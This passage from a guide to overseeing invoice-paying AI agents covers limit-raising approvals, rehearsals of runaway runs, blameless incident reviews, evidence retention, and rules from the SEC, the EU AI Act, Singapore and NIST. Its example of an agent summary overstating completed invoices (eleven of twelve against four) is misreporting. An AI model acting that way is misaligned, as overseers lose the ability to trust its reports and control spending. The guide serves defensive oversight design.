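A clerk with a supplier on the phone should be able to request a higher spending limit, because the clerk knows best how urgent the payment is. Someone with less at stake should approve the request. The clerk wants the run to finish and, if the extra spending comes from someone else's budget, benefits from a higher limit without bearing any of the cost.

In the earlier example, ten healthy runs and five runaways exceed $4 each day, so a third of the requests to raise the limit could concern runs that will never finish. The approver should see how many invoices are settled in the accounting system, how many of those the run has settled since its last check, and the proposed new limit. The approver should not rely only on the agent's own report of its progress.

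Seniority doesn't remove the conflict, as Maxio's chief executive found after exempting himself from his company's limits.

Slow approval can also cost money. Suppose the finance controller takes four hours to answer, and one of the ten suppliers whose payments are delayed charges a $50 late fee. If the clerk could raise a run's limit once, from $4 to $8, the five runaway runs could waste at most another $20 a day. For small amounts of model spending, separate approval would then cost more than it saves. Staff who expect a long wait may also ask for a high limit in advance, or split one job into several runs, each with its own $4 limit.

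The company could therefore let the clerk approve one $4 increase per run and send anything larger to the controller. The agent's payment limit needs a stricter rule, because raising it from $5,000 to $10,000 puts another $5,000 at risk with every transfer. Any increase should expire when the run ends.

### Rehearsals

A procedure that nobody has practiced may contain an old phone number or depend on a backup that doesn't open. The company can test its procedure with three exercises, all using a payment tool that cannot reach the bank.

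An engineer injects two tool failures, making the delivery search fail permanently for one order and making the payment tool complete a transfer but lose the reply. The exercise must measure how often the agents retry, whether they pay any invoice twice, and how long the alarm takes to reach a person. Ruling out a 1 percent rate of duplicate payments takes 300 trials, which would cost about $300 at a dollar a run.

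The company should simulate a runaway run twice, once with the automatic limit on, to test the software, and once with the limit off for the test run only, to time the staff. In each simulation, an engineer enters invented charges of $50 a minute in the ledger under the test run's identifier, while the run's sub-agents make cheap calls in a loop and another of its jobs waits in the scheduler's queue.

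The exercise must measure the detection, decision and stopping delays separately, along with any calls or queued jobs that get through after the stop. If those delays are 2, 14 and 1 minutes and the simulated loss is $50 a minute, the total is $850. The decision delay accounts for $700 of that, while a faster stop switch would save at most $50. In some exercises, the first contact should deliberately not answer, to test the fallback.

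In a timed restore, an engineer plants 50 errors in a copy of the accounting data, and staff have to find and repair them. The exercise must measure the time until the data is usable and the age of the newest change that survives, then compare these with the two recovery objectives. A restore that loses the morning's payments fails, even if it finishes in 20 minutes. The exercise must also count the errors that remain and the valid entries that the repair deleted.

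A few successful exercises are weak evidence that a team will reliably meet its deadline. A team that meets it 70 percent of the time would still pass four quarterly exercises in a row about 24 percent of the time. Recording how long each exercise took is more informative than recording only a pass, because reviewers can then see a team getting slower before it misses a deadline.

### Reviewing an incident without blame

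Suppose the finance controller raises the limit on a looping run to $40 and the run wastes all of it. The controller's screen showed eleven of twelve invoices complete, but that number came from the agent's summary, and the accounting system listed only four as complete. Disciplining the controller would leave the same misleading number on the screen for the next person.

In a review without blame, reviewers ask what each person knew at the time and why the decision seemed reasonable. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes, and if they do, the company loses information it needs to prevent the next one. The review must still lead to repairs, each with an owner and a deadline. Here, an engineer would replace the agent's count with the accounting system's. Suspected fraud needs a separate investigation.

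Blaming the model is no more useful, because saying "the agent misread the record" doesn't explain why the payment tool accepted the wrong amount. The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence, as the Replit agent's "confession" showed.

An agent may behave differently when someone repeats its task, so the review depends on what the company saved from the original run:

| Evidence to preserve | What it can establish |
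|---|---|
| The full text of every prompt and response, with the tool descriptions | Which instructions and facts the model received |
| Every tool result as the tool returned it | Whether a record was wrong then, even if someone has since corrected it |
| The version number, model name and settings | Which system to test |
| Ledger entries, limit changes and breaker events | When a control acted or could have acted |
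| Each approval, with the information on the approver's screen | Why a person let the run continue |
| Records from the bank and the supplier | What happened outside the company |

Staff should copy this evidence before they repair anything, because a restore can overwrite it. Storage is affordable. At four characters per token, the 178,000 tokens of the example run are about 0.7 megabytes. Ten thousand such runs a day would add about 7 gigabytes daily, or 1.3 terabytes over six months, and much of that is repeated text that compresses well. Some evidence may never be available, such as reasoning tokens that the provider doesn't show.

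With saved prompts, the reviewers can repeatedly restart the model just before the faulty step. If it approves the wrong invoice in 30 of 100 replays with the original delivery record and in 2 of 100 with a clearer one, the record's wording probably contributed to the error. If the error never returns in ten replays, it may still be rare.

### The US market access rule

Stockbrokers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed, because a faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone reacts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, including brokers that let customers trade through them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out the requirements, and most have a close counterpart in the invoice system:

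| Requirement for brokers | Counterpart in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold | Refuse calls and payments that would exceed a limit |
| Reject orders of an inappropriate price or size, and apparent duplicates | Refuse payments above the amount due, and second payments for an invoice |
| Give trading access only to approved people and accounts | Give a bank credential only to the payment agent |
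| Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Report each payment to the accounts department at once |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Rehearse and review the whole procedure |

The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply and that the review took place.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control." It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but it can't hand over the financial limits, and it stays responsible for the whole system.

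The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives the staff's nonbinding reading of the rule. Only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker can use another company's software as long as it keeps control of that software. It should be ready to explain why it chose each threshold and how that threshold limits its exposure. A broker with several separate control systems has to coordinate them. Such coordination would have caught the fault in TokenOps, where two processes each had the full budget. Manual checks are enough only for orders that people handle entirely by hand.

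FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, asks firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance whether they use automated controls to reverse temporary changes to credit limits on time. It also asks how they train traders to request such changes.

The neighboring rule for over-the-counter derivatives dealers supports separating the requester from the approver. It calls for risk monitoring that is independent of the trading units that create the risk. Risk managers must be independent of those units or senior to them. Named employees can commit the dealer to particular types of transaction, within any set limits. A company too small for a separate risk department could use the seniority option.

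Rule 15c3-5 doesn't bind a company just because it uses agents to pay invoices. It works best for actions with a price and a size that a program can check, which an e-mail to a supplier lacks. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital released its faulty software, so written controls and yearly certifications don't guarantee that a limit will work.

### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

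The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements on oversight and logs cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, moved their start to December 2, 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The postponement followed delays in work on technical standards and national enforcement bodies.

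Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. It probably covers an agent that screens job applicants but not a system that only pays suppliers' invoices. The Act doesn't define "AI agent," but the European Commission has confirmed that agents can qualify as AI systems under the Act, according to the law firm ECIJA (*European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, 2026).

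The most relevant official texts are the European Commission's *Article 12* on records, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 26* on deployers, the organizations that use a system.

| Subject | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Logs | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
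| Monitoring | The provider must design the system so that overseers can detect anomalies and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Deployers must monitor its operation |
| Authority | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Stopping | Overseers must be able to override or reverse an output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" |
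| Suspension | Deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay |

A company that builds its own hiring agent and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

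None of these three articles sets a spending limit or a maximum time for stopping a run. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights more than the operator's money. Deployers must report "serious incidents" to the provider immediately. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, these include death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A $50,000 cloud bill that an agent runs up for its own operator would not normally qualify.

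A high-risk system that is already in service when the duties take effect becomes subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. An operator who has to replace a retired model should therefore get legal advice on whether the replacement counts as a significant change.

A system outside the high-risk category can still be subject to other binding laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability rules among those that may apply to providers of agents. If the invoice system stores the bank details of self-employed suppliers, data protection law affects how long the company may keep its traces.

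### Advice from Singapore and NIST

Singapore's government has published a governance framework specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry announced it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), and the regulator that wrote it issued an update on May 20, 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework recommends that organizations assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

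Organizations don't have to follow the framework, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers agents bought from other companies as well as those built in-house.

In the United States, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) aims to help industry develop voluntary technical standards and open protocols so that agents can act securely for their users and work with one another. In spring 2026, NIST was still collecting experience from finance, health care and education. It had also released a concept paper on identifying agents and authorizing their actions, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In the invoice system, a standard for this could help the bank confirm which run requested a transfer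 and whether the company had already revoked that run's permission to pay.
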